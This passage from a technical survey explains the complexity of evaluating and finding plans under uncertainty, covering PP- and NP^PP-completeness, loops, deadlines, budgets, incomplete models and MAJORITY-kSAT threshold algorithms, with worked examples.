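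### What a finished plan saves the reviewer

If every action is deterministic, checking a sequence of actions is in P, since an algorithm only has to follow it from state to state and see whether it ends in the goal. Finding a sequence that reaches the goal is harder, since deciding whether one of polynomial length exists is NP-complete.

*Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of turning this search into a satisfiability problem. The formula has one variable for each fact at each moment and one for each action at each step. Its clauses fix the starting state and the goal, allow at most one action per step, and make every fact change as the chosen action requires. Each satisfying assignment represents exactly one plan. A task with 30 facts, 10 actions and 20 steps needs about 830 variables.

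When outcomes are uncertain, a reviewer who is given a plan doesn't have to search for one, but still has to count the outcomes in which it succeeds. Suppose an E-MAJSAT formula has 30 variables and the planner controls 10. The planner can set those 10 in 1,024 ways, and each setting leaves about a million assignments to chance. Checking one setting by brute force means going through about a million cases, while searching all the settings this way means going through about a billion.

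A plan that solves a deterministic task also serves as proof that it works, because anyone can verify it quickly. When outcomes are uncertain, the plan alone does not prove its probability of success, and nobody knows a general way to supply a short proof. Even if a planner correctly states that a plan's probability of success exceeds the threshold, a reviewer who wants to confirm this still faces a PP-complete problem.

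Checking a given plan with uncertain outcomes is at least as hard as finding a short deterministic one. This follows from NP being contained in PP, and it can also be shown directly. For example, a deterministic domain might have eight actions, one of which does nothing, and the problem is to decide whether 20 steps can reach the goal. We can add an action that tosses three coins to choose one of the eight actions and carries it out, with no effect if the chosen action isn't possible in the current state. Repeating the new action 20 times is a fixed plan, and its success probability is the share of the 8^20 sequences that reach the goal. This probability is above zero exactly when a working sequence exists. If only one sequence works, it is 1/2^60, or about one in 10^18.

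The exact success probability of this random plan would also give the number of working sequences. Speck and colleagues report that counting the plans of a deterministic task is #P-complete, so the harder kind of problem arises even without chance.

The reviewer avoids the search only if the plan is also complete. Some planning programs produce partially ordered plans, which list the steps but don't fully fix their order. One such plan for the sand castle has three digs and two building attempts, with at least two digs before each attempt. Depending on the order, it succeeds with probability 0.65625 or 0.671875. The average over all permitted orders is about 0.661, so at θ = 0.66 the plan passes on its best order and on average, but fails on its worst. Littman and colleagues show that evaluating a plan by its best order is NP^PP-complete, as hard as finding a plan. Evaluating it by its worst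 order is complete for the complementary class co-NP^PP, while evaluating it by the average remains PP-complete.

### How large the gap is

PP lies inside NP^PP, so finding a short plan is at least as hard as checking one, but nobody has proved that it is harder. If P equals PP, both problems can be solved in polynomial time. An NP program could then compute the PP oracle's answers itself, so NP^PP would equal NP. NP lies inside PP, so it would equal P too.

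PP and NP^PP could also be equal without being easy. PP would then contain the whole polynomial hierarchy, because NP^PP does. Toda's theorem gives a weaker result, since it needs a program that can query a PP oracle many times.

Littman and colleagues take the position of the hierarchy as a sign that NP^PP is, in a crude sense, close to PSPACE. They also mention early experiments in which random instances of PP problems behaved much like random instances of NP problems, and hope that search methods developed for satisfiability will carry over. These experiments don't conflict with the hardness results, which concern the worst case rather than typical instances.

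### Plans of any size

Before the work on short plans, Littman's *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) studied plan existence with no limit on plan size. This problem is PSPACE-complete if plans may run for only a polynomial number of steps, and EXP-complete if they may run for longer.

| Type of domain | Checking a given plan | Is there a short plan? | Any plan with a polynomial horizon? | Any plan at all? |
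|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, succinct | in P | NP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain, succinct | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |
| Uncertain, flat | in P | NP-complete | P-complete | P-complete |

(The first two columns of results refer to fixed sequences and acyclic plans.)

A size limit makes the succinct problem easier because it puts all the planner's choices before all the coin tosses. One can guess a short plan as a whole, even if it branches, and then evaluate it with one count. An unlimited plan may respond differently to every possible course of events, so the planner's choices alternate with coin tosses. Suppose the planner sets a formula's variable x1, a coin toss sets y1, the planner sets x2, a coin toss sets y2, and so on. With m coin tosses, a success probability above 1 − 1/2^m has to be exactly 1. The planner can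 achieve it only if there is an x1 such that for every y1 there is an x2 such that for every y2, and so on, the formula holds. Deciding whether this is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Deciding whether a good plan exists is no harder than PSPACE because a program can explore the tree of choices and outcomes one path at a time, taking the best value over the planner's choices and the average over chance outcomes. For 30 variables and 20 steps, it must store about 20 states of 30 bits each, plus some running totals. The plan could need a separate instruction for each of up to 2^600 histories. So the program can find out in limited memory that a good plan exists, even though the plan may be too large to write down.

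Without a limit on the number of steps, the alternation can last exponentially long. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) sketches a proof of EXP-hardness that uses this alternation to simulate a machine with limited memory and unlimited time. Littman's own proof used a game called G4, which Rintanen describes in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*. Two players take turns changing the truth values of their own variables, and whoever first makes a given formula true wins. In the planning version, the planner is one player and the other moves at random. A random opponent is enough because it has some chance of making the right moves, so only a planner with a winning strategy is certain not to lose.

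The number of steps affects the complexity of deterministic planning too. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that plan existence is PSPACE-complete if there is no limit on plan length. Plans can be very long. A standard example is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which needs 2^d − 1 moves for d disks, as *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) notes, so twenty disks take more than a million moves. *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (2024) reports that a problem in which one agent acts first and another plans in response is also PSPACE-complete in general, but falls to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when plans have polynomial length.

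A limit on plan size may exclude the best plan. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, constructs a domain that draws a random formula and has the planner bet on whether it has a satisfying assignment. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always earns a reward of 2. For a bet on "satisfiable", the domain draws a random assignment, and the reward is 2^(n+1) if it satisfies the formula and 1 if not, where n is the number of variables. The expected reward for betting "satisfiable" is 1 if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least 3 − 1/2^n if it has one, so the best plan has to bet correctly on every formula that might come up. Liberatore proves that if plans of polynomial size could always do as well as the best plans of any size, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most theorists consider unlikely. So even when the answer to plan existence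 is no, a plan larger than the size limit may still exceed the threshold.

In flat domains, by contrast, a size limit makes the problem harder. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best plan of unlimited size there is complete for P, and polynomial-time methods for it were already known. Finding a good short plan is NP-complete, by a reduction that turns the three-variable formula into a domain with 19 states. The first action draws one of the two clauses at random. The next three set x1, x2 and x3, and the last ends the plan, which succeeds if the setting satisfies the clause drawn. A larger plan could branch on the clause drawn and choose a setting that satisfies it, so it would always succeed, even if no assignment satisfied both clauses. A five-step plan has no room for such a branch, so the planner needs one setting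 that satisfies both. The size limit makes the problem harder because it rules out the complete list of the best action for every state and step, which in a flat domain is small enough to write down and easy to compute.

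## How loops, deadlines and budgets change the difficulty

Plan evaluation is PP-complete when the domain is succinct and the plan never repeats a step. It is easier in a flat domain, and harder in a succinct domain if the plan contains a loop. A large deadline or budget can also make a plan hard to evaluate, even if its model has only a few states.

### Flat domains

Littman and colleagues proved that in a flat domain, evaluating fixed sequences and acyclic plans is PL-complete. PL, short for probabilistic logspace, is the counterpart of PP for programs whose memory may grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a domain with a billion states, such a program can store a few 30-bit numbers, which is enough to simulate a plan because it only needs to store the current state and step.

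The hardness proof uses the same fact to turn a program into a flat domain. A program with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations, meaning combinations of memory contents and position in the program. The domain can list them all as states, and a single action can carry out the program's next step.

PL lies inside P, and its problems also suit parallel computers. A loop in the plan doesn't change the class. Suppose someone on the beach keeps trying to build a castle without a moat. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, and after each failure the tide ends the project with probability 1/3. Infinitely many trajectories lead to a castle, but one equation adds them up. If p is the success probability, then

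p = 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 × p

and so p = 1/2. In general there is one equation for each combination of state and plan step, and a computer can solve them all in polynomial time.

Loops can make it easier to find a good plan. In a flat domain, plan existence for looping plans is NP-complete in general, but P-complete if the plan may have at least as many steps as the domain has actions. With no time limit, the best action depends only on the current state. A plan therefore needs only one step per action, and after each step it can jump to the step for the best action in the new state.

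Partially ordered plans are harder to evaluate, even in flat domains. Evaluation is NP-complete if a plan is judged by its best ordering, co-NP-complete if judged by its worst, and PP-complete if judged by the average.

### Loops in succinct domains

In a succinct domain, a short loop can run for an exponentially long time. For example, 30 variables can represent the digits of a binary number, and one action can add 1 to that number. A plan that starts from zero and repeats the action until all the variables are true takes 2^30 − 1 steps, more than a billion, although the domain and the plan fit on a page.

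Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating looping plans in succinct domains is PSPACE-complete, even if the domain has a single action and nothing is random. Their proof makes that action perform one step of an arbitrary computer with a polynomial amount of memory:

1. A string of bits describes the computer's configuration, including whether it has accepted its input. The domain has one variable for each bit.
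2. A circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates computes the next configuration from the current one. Its size is polynomial, and the domain has one more variable for each gate.
3. Each gate becomes a small decision tree that tests the gate's inputs. The trees are in an order that puts every gate after its inputs, so one use of the action, compute, works through the whole circuit.
4. The plan repeats compute until the computer accepts, which is the goal.

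The plan's success probability is 1 if the computer accepts and 0 if it doesn't. A fast method for evaluating looping plans would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The problem is also no harder than PSPACE. Evaluating a looping plan in a flat domain takes memory proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. A succinct domain has 2^n states, so the memory needed is proportional to n. The evaluation algorithm needs coin tosses if the domain is random, but Simon showed in 1977 that allowing coin tosses doesn't enlarge PSPACE.

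For short looping plans, plan existence and plan checking are both PSPACE-complete. Plan existence is no harder than checking because a program with polynomial memory can try all the short plans one after another.

A limit on the number of steps puts evaluation back in PP if the limit is at most polynomial in the size of the domain, because one can then write out the loop as an acyclic plan with a copy of every plan step for each moment. The probability of success within the limit is a lower bound on the probability without it, but the bound may be loose. Ten attempts at the castle between tides succeed with probability 0.4995, close to the 1/2 achieved without a limit. The counting plan is certain to reach its goal if there is no limit, but its probability of doing so within a thousand steps is 0.

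### Deadlines for tasks in sequence

A plan must often reach its goal by a deadline. Suppose a machine may need four repairs, which take 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours. Each is needed with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a mechanic does the needed repairs one after another. We want the probability that the work takes at most 8 hours.

Of the 16 equally likely combinations of repairs, nine take at most 8 hours, so the probability of meeting an 8-hour deadline is 9/16. For a 7-hour deadline it is 7/16. The difference of 2/16 is the probability that the work takes exactly 8 hours, so exactly two combinations, 2 + 6 and 3 + 5, add up to 8. Anyone who can compute deadline probabilities can therefore count how many selections from a list of numbers add up to a given total, which is the problem of counting subset sums.

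Cohen, Shimony and Weiss (2015), in *Estimating the Probability of Meeting a Deadline in Hierarchical Plans*, use a similar reduction from the #P-complete problem of counting the sets of objects that a knapsack can hold. Each object becomes a task whose duration is either the object's weight or zero, with equal probability, and the knapsack's capacity becomes the deadline. With n objects, the number of sets that fit is 2^n times the probability of meeting the deadline. Counting the outcomes that meet a deadline is therefore #P-complete.

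Subset sums are hard to count because the digits of the numbers can encode a formula. Take (x or y) and (x or z), which has five satisfying assignments, and let seven tasks each take either the time in the table or no time, with probability 1/2:

| Hours | Role of the task |
|---|---|
| 11 | x, which appears in both clauses |
| 10 | y, which appears in the first clause |
| 1 | z, which appears in the second clause |
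| 20 and 30 | fillers for the first clause |
| 2 and 3 | fillers for the second clause |

The tens digit of the total belongs to the first clause and the units digit to the second. Neither digit can exceed 7, so nothing carries over, and a total of 44 hours requires a 4 in both places. If the first clause is true, x and y contribute 1 or 2 to the tens digit, and exactly one choice of fillers brings it to 4. If the clause is false, they contribute nothing, and the fillers alone can only make 0, 2, 3 or 5. The second clause works the same way. Each satisfying assignment therefore corresponds to exactly one combination of tasks that takes 44 hours. Of the 128 combinations, 80 take at most 44 hours and 75 take at most 43, so 5 take exactly 44, one for each satisfying assignment.

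Each further clause adds a digit, so 100 clauses lead to durations with about 100 digits. The problem's difficulty depends on these large numbers. If durations are short and in whole hours, a computer can keep track of the probability of each possible total so far. Fifty tasks of up to 1,000 hours each have at most 50,001 possible totals, which a computer can handle easily.

In *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, Haase and Kiefer (2015) proved that the threshold version is PP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a sum of independent random delays stays within a limit with at least a given probability. Researchers had previously known only that it was NP-hard. The proof uses a known translation from formulas to subset sums that preserves the number of solutions. It then finds two counts, like the 80 and 75 above, by binary search and subtracts one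 from the other.

One question about a formula thus becomes many questions about deadlines, whereas the reduction from MAJSAT to plan evaluation needed only one question about a plan. The deadline test is still unlikely to be in NP, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if it were. The same is true of the underlying subset problem, which Garey and Johnson's 1979 catalogue of hard problems listed as NP-hard but left open whether it was in NP.

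### Parallel and shared tasks

If a project's tasks run in parallel and are independent, the probability of meeting its deadline is easy to compute. The project meets the deadline if every task does, so the probability is the product of the tasks' individual probabilities. The expected duration of such a project is also easy to compute. For tasks in sequence, it is the sum of their expected durations.

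Combining the two arrangements makes even the expected duration NP-hard to compute. Cohen and colleagues show this by adding one task of fixed length in parallel with a sequence. In the repair example, compare an extra task of 8.5 hours with one of 8.25 hours. The shorter task reduces the project's duration by a quarter of an hour if the repairs take 8 hours or less, and otherwise makes no difference. The expected duration therefore falls by 1/4 × 9/16, and dividing this by 1/4 gives 9/16, the probability of meeting the deadline.

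In many projects, one task also has to wait for several others, and several tasks may wait for the same one. Hagstrom proved in 1988 that computing the probability of meeting a deadline is #P-complete for such projects, even if each task has only two possible durations. *Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Möhring, 2001) gives a proof that converts network reliability, the probability that a route without failed links connects two points, into a scheduling problem. Each link becomes a task that takes no time if the link fails and a fixed time if it works. The fixed times are chosen so that every route has the same total length L. The project then takes time L exactly when some route has no failed links.

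A small case has five tasks, each of which takes either its full time or no time, with probability 1/2:

| Task | Full time | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day | – |
| B | 2 days | – |
| C | 1 day | A |
| D | 2 days | A |
| E | 1 day | B and C |

The project has three chains of tasks, A–D, A–C–E and B–E, and each takes 3 days at full length. In 15 of the 32 outcomes at least one chain does take 3 days, so the project finishes within 2 days with probability 17/32, or about 0.531. Multiplying the probabilities that each chain finishes within 2 days gives 3/4 × 7/8 × 3/4, or about 0.492. The product is too low because the chains share tasks A and E. (Möhring shows that treating shared tasks as independent copies never overstates the probability of meeting a deadline.)

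The durations in this proof never exceed the number of tasks, so the difficulty comes from the shared tasks, not from large numbers. Hagstrom also showed that, unless P equals NP, no method runs in time polynomial in the number of possible values of the project's duration.

Large numbers again add to the difficulty in series-parallel projects, which are built by repeatedly placing parts in sequence or side by side. Möhring reports that the deadline problem is still NP-hard for these projects, but it can be solved in time proportional to the cube of the number of tasks if every duration is 0 or 1.

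A reviewer can't avoid these calculations by using average durations. Suppose eight tasks run in parallel and each independently takes between 0 and 2 days, with all durations in that range equally likely. Each task takes 1 day on average, but the probability that all eight finish within a day is only 1/256.

### Budgets

Money, fuel and other costs add up in the same way as hours. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study Markov chains in which every transition has a cost. A Markov chain moves between states at random without anyone choosing actions, so it can represent a plan that is already fixed. The problem is to decide whether the total cost of reaching a target state stays within a budget with at least a given probability.

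If the chain has no cycles, this problem is PP-complete. It is in PP because a simulation can keep track of the cost so far, and it is PP-hard by reduction from the subset problem used for the deadline result. Computing the expected total cost takes only polynomial time, with or without cycles.

Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016), in *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, use airport security as an example of a cycle with a time limit. Nine out of ten passengers go through a standard 20-minute check. The others go through a 15-minute first stage, any number of extra 5-minute screenings, and a 10-minute final stage. After the first stage and after each extra screening, the probability of another screening is 0.2. The average time is about 20.6 minutes, but this doesn't show how long the slowest passengers take. A passenger needs more than 30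 minutes only after at least two extra screenings, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so 99.6% get through within 30 minutes. (The paper gives 21.3 minutes and 99.996%, which don't fit the probabilities it describes.) The airport would have to allow 50 minutes for 99.999% of passengers to get through.

This example is easy, but in general cycles seem to make the problem harder. Haase and Kiefer show that with cycles it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a given series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. A short series can produce enormous numbers. For example, squaring 2 thirty times in a row gives a number with more than 300 million decimal digits.

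The construction represents addition by a branch, where the chain enters one part or another, and multiplication by a sequence, where it passes through one part and then another. The total cost records which transitions the chain has used. The probability of one particular total cost is the result of the arithmetic divided by a known number.

Haase and Kiefer placed the version of the problem that allows cycles in PSPACE, and two years later Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey placed it in the counting hierarchy. This hierarchy starts with PP, continues with PP given an oracle for PP, and so on. It lies inside PSPACE, and theorists believe it is smaller. The proof groups together all paths that use each transition equally often, since they have the same cost and probability. A classical formula for counting round trips in a network gives the number of paths in each group.

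A planner who can choose actions faces a harder problem, because the best choice may depend on the money already spent. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. For the second step, the planner can choose an action that costs 3 or one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. Always choosing the same action keeps to the budget with probability 1/2. Choosing the fixed cost if the first step cost 1, and the uncertain cost if it cost 3, raises this to 3/4. Deciding whether any strategy keeps to the budget with at least a required probability is PSPACE-complete without cycles and EXP-complete with them.

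### Incomplete models

So far the model has been known exactly, even when outcomes were uncertain, but a modeller may also be unsure what an action requires or does. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the modeller mark preconditions and effects as possible and give each a probability. Each choice of which ones are real is a completion of the model. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it works.

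Trying again improves the chances of success when each attempt fails independently, but it doesn't help with this kind of uncertainty. If a robot's gripper has a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, every attempt to lift one will fail.

In one worked example, a plan has two actions and there are three doubts, which makes eight completions. The first action achieves the goal unless it needs a fact that is false at the start, which is the first doubt. If it does need that fact, it has no effect, and the plan works only if the second action achieves the goal, which is the second doubt. The third doubt concerns a side effect that doesn't change whether the plan works. The plan works in six of the eight completions, so its robustness is 3/4 if all are equally likely. If the first action needs the missing fact with probability 0.9, the robustness falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

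The figure also depends on what happens when an action's preconditions are not met. Nguyen and colleagues let the plan continue. If the plan ended there instead, it would succeed in only four of the eight completions.

Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, report that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete and equivalent to weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of a formula's satisfying assignments. For example, the formula (x or y) and (x or z) can be encoded as a planning problem. Three actions may or may not make x, y and z true, respectively, so the model has eight possible completions. Four more actions have known effects. Two of them make the first clause true, one if x is true and the other if y is true, and the other two do the same for the second clause with x and z. If the goal is to make both clauses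 true, a plan that performs all seven actions works in five of the eight completions, one for each satisfying assignment. So even when every action has a fixed effect, uncertainty about those effects can make a plan as hard to evaluate as one with random outcomes.

### Other measures of success

Recent work shows that the choice of objective can make a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) hard to evaluate even in a flat domain. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study an objective that scores a policy by the best of K attempts. Developers often score language models this way on programming and mathematics. If each attempt either passes or fails, and passes independently with probability p, then at least one of K attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The difficulty arises when rewards add up during an attempt.

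Poiani and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an action is nearly as good as the alternatives, if "nearly" allows only an exponentially small gap. Their reduction from subset sums works even for two attempts. They note that the difficulty comes from computing the exact value of a given policy, not from choosing among policies. They conclude that the problem is not in NP, but a hardness proof alone cannot establish that. Much coarser approximations take only polynomial time.

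The argument that used an extra task in the expected-duration proof also shows that two attempts are enough to make the problem hard. Suppose the first attempt earns each of the rewards 2, 3, 5 and 6 independently with probability 1/2, the second earns a fixed reward of 8.5, and the score is the larger of the two totals. Lowering the fixed reward to 8.25 reduces the expected score by 1/4 × 9/16, because 9 of the 16 possible combinations add up to at most 8. Two exact expected scores are therefore enough to calculate the number of such combinations. This makes computing the exact value of a fixed policy #P-hard under this objective, whereas its ordinary expected reward can be computed in polynomial time.

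In *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, Tsai, Phalakarn and colleagues (2025) consider policies that divide a quantity among several actions instead of choosing one at random, as a gambler divides money among several games. Each game still has a random result. They prove that it is #P-hard to decide whether the resulting distribution of the money reaches a target with more than a given probability, even if there is only one action and so no choice to make.

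Subset sums appear here too. If a gambler stakes 2, 3, 5 and 6 chips on four games and keeps or loses each stake with probability 1/2, the probability of keeping at least 8 chips is 9/16, because 9 of the 16 possible subsets of the stakes add up to 8 or more. When the transitions divide the quantity instead of moving it at random, the problem is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, which Tsai and colleagues describe as a long-standing open problem about linear recurrences.

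| Feature | Complexity of evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flat domain, with or without loops | PL-complete, so in P | Littman and colleagues |
| Succinct domain, no loops | PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |
| Succinct domain, loops | PSPACE-complete, even with one deterministic action | Littman and colleagues |
| Deadline, independent tasks in parallel | polynomial time | Cohen and colleagues |
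| Deadline, tasks in sequence, exact count | #P-complete | Cohen and colleagues |
| Deadline, tasks in sequence, threshold test | PP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
| Expected duration, sequence and parallel combined | NP-hard | Cohen and colleagues |
| Deadline, shared tasks, exact probability | #P-complete | Hagstrom, with a proof in Möhring |
| Budget, no cycles | PP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
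| Budget, cycles | hard for PP and PosSLP, in the counting hierarchy | Haase and colleagues |
| Incomplete model, exact robustness | #P-complete | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Best of K attempts, exact comparison of actions | NP-hard | Poiani and colleagues |
| Divided quantity, random transitions | #P-hard, even with one action | Tsai and colleagues |

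## Threshold tests that are easier than the exact probability

The proof that plan evaluation is PP-complete uses formulas whose clauses can have any length. For formulas with bounded clause length, *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) gives a much faster test. For any fixed clause length k and any fixed rational threshold θ, its algorithm decides in linear time whether at least a fraction θ of all assignments satisfies a k-CNF formula. The best earlier method took exponential time. Researchers had long expected MAJSAT to stay hard when no clause has more than three variables, as satisfiability and many other hard problems about formulas do.

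Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-complete, even for 2-CNF formulas. Binary search with the threshold test doesn't give an efficient exact count, because for n variables it requires thresholds with up to n binary digits, and the theorem covers only thresholds that stay fixed as the formula grows. For example, the algorithm can find the first ten binary digits of the fraction in linear time, but not the last ten.

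### Clauses with two variables

For a 2-CNF formula and a threshold of 1/2, the algorithm picks clauses one at a time, never two that share a variable, until it has three or can find no more.

If the test finds three clauses that share no variables, the answer is no. Each clause holds with probability at most 3/4, and clauses with no shared variables are independent, so all three hold with probability at most 27/64, or about 0.42. The rest of the formula cannot raise this bound.

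If the algorithm finds at most two clauses, they contain at most four variables. Every other clause must contain at least one of these variables, since otherwise the algorithm would have picked it too. There are at most sixteen ways to set them, and each setting makes every clause true, false, or dependent on a single variable that must take a particular value. The solutions under each setting are therefore easy to count, and the sum of these counts is the exact total.

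For example, take

(a or b) and (c or d) and (c or e)

The first two clauses share no variable, and every clause contains at least one of a, b, c and d. Nine of the sixteen settings of these four variables satisfy the first two clauses. In six of the nine, c is true and e can take either value, which gives 12 assignments. In the other three, c is false and e has to be true, which gives 3. The total is 15 out of 32, so the answer is no.

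Lower thresholds take more work. At a threshold of 1/100, the algorithm needs seventeen separate clauses to justify a no, since (3/4)^17 is about 0.0075. With sixteen or fewer, it may have to try 3^16 (about 43 million) settings. The number of settings grows only polynomially in 1/θ, so for 2-CNF formulas the test still takes polynomial time if the threshold shrinks slowly as the formula grows. Whenever the answer is yes, the algorithm also gives the exact number of satisfying assignments. Counting is therefore hard only for 2-CNF formulas that a tiny fraction of assignments satisfy.

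### Sunflowers

When each clause has three variables and θ = 1/2, the answer is no if six clauses share no variables, because a random assignment satisfies all six with probability (7/8)^6, or about 0.449. If the largest set of such clauses has at most five, every three-variable clause contains at least one variable from that set. Setting those variables leaves a 2-CNF formula, but counting its satisfying assignments may still be too hard.

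Sometimes the algorithm has to answer without counting the satisfying assignments. Suppose the variable x appears unnegated in every clause. Setting x to true satisfies the formula, so at least half of all assignments satisfy it and the answer is yes. The exact fraction also depends on how many assignments satisfy the formula when x is false, and setting x to false can leave any 2-CNF formula.

Akmal and Williams deal with such cases by looking for sunflowers. A sunflower is a set of clauses that have a "core" of literals in common (a literal is a variable or its negation) and share no variables outside it. One with core x might consist of the eight clauses (x or a1 or b1) to (x or a8 or b8). If x is false, all eight pairs have to hold, which has probability (3/4)^8, or about 0.1. Suppose the formula also contains a clause without x, such as (u or v or w). If x is true, this clause still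 fails one time in eight. The fraction of satisfying assignments is then at most

1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 7/8 ≈ 0.488

and the answer is no.

The algorithm for 3-CNF formulas at θ = 1/2 goes as follows:

1. If one literal appears in every clause, answer yes.
2. Pick three-variable clauses that share no variables. If there are six or more, answer no.
3. Otherwise, go through all settings of their variables that satisfy them. For each one, pick two-variable clauses that share no variables from the formula that remains.
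4. If there are very many of these, answer no. Either three of them were in the original formula, or at least eight came from clauses with the same literal. Those eight form a sunflower, and step 1 guarantees a clause without that literal.
5. If there are never that many, count exactly, as in the two-variable case.

This takes linear time, but the constant factor in the analysis is more than 10^118. Akmal and Williams call their analysis extremely loose and say a smaller factor is certainly possible.

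For longer clauses the core can contain several literals, and the original proof becomes very intricate. *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* (Tantau, 2022) gives a simpler proof. It uses the fact that for every k and every threshold there is a gap just below the threshold, a range of fractions that no k-CNF formula can have. For 2-CNF formulas and θ = 1/2, the largest possible fraction below 1/2 is 15/32, the value in the example above. Without a limit on clause length there are no gaps, because every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2 belongs to some formula.

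Tantau's algorithm replaces each large sunflower with its core. For instance, it replaces the six clauses (x or y1) to (x or y6) with the single clause x. The only assignments lost are those with x false and all six y's true, which are at most 1/128 of the total. This is less than 1/32, so a fraction of at least 1/2 can't drop below 1/2, because it would have to land in the gap. The algorithm repeats this until no large sunflowers remain. By a 1960 theorem of Erdős and Rado, the remaining formula has a bounded size, however long the original was, so the algorithm can check it by brute force.

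The gap also means that a good enough estimate answers the question. For a 2-CNF formula, an estimate with an error below 1/64 can distinguish 1/2 from 15/32. Tantau points out that random sampling therefore decides the "at least" question for every k, with a small chance of error, and that Luca Trevisan's deterministic estimation method does so with certainty.

Another consequence is that every "no" answer has a short proof. If a k-CNF formula misses the threshold, then so does some small set of its clauses, whose size depends only on k and θ. The three separate clauses in the two-variable case are such a set. Satisfiability doesn't have this property, since there are arbitrarily long unsatisfiable 2-CNF formulas that become satisfiable if any one clause is removed.

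The known bounds on these constants are enormous. For 3-CNF formulas, the running time that Akmal and Williams can guarantee grows like a tower of exponents that gets taller as the threshold falls. Tantau thinks it very unclear whether the bounds on the gaps are close to the true widths, and leaves open even the width of the gap below 1/2 for 3-CNF formulas.

### "At least half" and "more than half"

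The choice between "at least half" and "more than half" can affect the complexity for k-CNF formulas, though not for formulas with no limit on clause length. Akmal and Williams proved that deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a k-CNF formula is in P for k up to 3, but NP-complete for k of 4 or more.

The hardness proof takes only a few lines. Take any 3-CNF formula and add a new variable x to every clause, which makes it a 4-CNF formula. If a fraction f of assignments satisfied the old formula, then a fraction

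1/2 + f/2

satisfies the new one. This is always at least half. It is more than half exactly when the old formula has a satisfying assignment, and finding that out is NP-complete. If the old formula is a 2-CNF, the same construction gives a 3-CNF and an easy question, because satisfiability is easy for 2-CNF formulas.

Tantau worked out the complexity of the "more than" test for every k and every threshold. Each case is either NP-complete, complete for NL (a class inside P that contains satisfiability for 2-CNF formulas), or simpler still. The difficulty doesn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold:

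| Question about a 4-CNF formula | Complexity |
|---|---|
| More than 15/16? | trivial |
| More than 3/4? | NL-complete |
| More than 1/2? | NP-complete |
| More than 63/128? | NL-complete |
| More than 15/32? | NP-complete |

The top row is trivial because a single clause of four variables already rules out 1/16 of all assignments. The other rows depend on whether a formula can have a fraction exactly equal to the threshold and still have a clause with room for more variables. The formula with the single clause x has a fraction of exactly 1/2, and its clause has room for three more variables, enough to attach any 3-CNF formula. A 4-CNF formula can also have a fraction of exactly 63/128, but not if it contains a one-variable clause.

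A reviewer can often avoid the issue with a threshold such as 0.9 or 1/3. The fraction for a formula is always a whole number divided by a power of 2, so it can't equal either value. "More than" and "at least" are then the same test, and that test is easy.

### Small thresholds and long clauses

The standard translation into 3-CNF doesn't carry over the hardness of MAJSAT, because it adds auxiliary variables without adding satisfying assignments. If a formula has 30 variables and its translation has 100, a majority of the original assignments becomes only about 1/2^71 of the new ones. Adding dummy satisfying assignments would bring the threshold back to one half, but it requires clauses longer than 3-CNF allows.

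So the hard questions about 3-CNF formulas are those with tiny thresholds. Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis showed that the test is PP-complete for 3-CNF formulas if the threshold may shrink exponentially with the number of variables. (Estimates with a fixed margin of error are no help with such small fractions either.)

One long clause is enough to bring this difficulty back to the threshold 1/2. Suppose the question is whether a 3-CNF formula has a fraction f of at least 1/2^t. Akmal and Williams add a new variable x to every clause, and then add one long clause with t further variables:

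(not x or y1 or y2 or ... or yt)

If x is false, the original formula has to hold, which has probability f. If x is true, only the long clause matters, and it fails with probability 1/2^t. The new formula therefore has the fraction

1/2 × f + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2^t)

which is at least 1/2 exactly when f is at least 1/2^t. The long clause makes up the distance to one half so precisely that the answer depends on a tiny difference. No k-CNF formula can do this, because its clauses all fail too often.

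With one long clause, the "at least half" test is PP-complete for k of 4 or more and NP-hard for k = 3. It stays in P for k = 2, even if the number of long clauses grows logarithmically with the number of variables. One can count the assignments that satisfy a long clause by subtracting those that violate it from the total. Violating the clause fixes every variable in it.

### When the planner controls some variables

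E-MAJSAT, the problem used to prove that plan existence is NP^PP-complete, also becomes easier with short clauses. Akmal and Williams proved that E-MAJ-kSAT, the version for k-CNF formulas, is in P for k = 2 and NP-complete for k ≥ 3.

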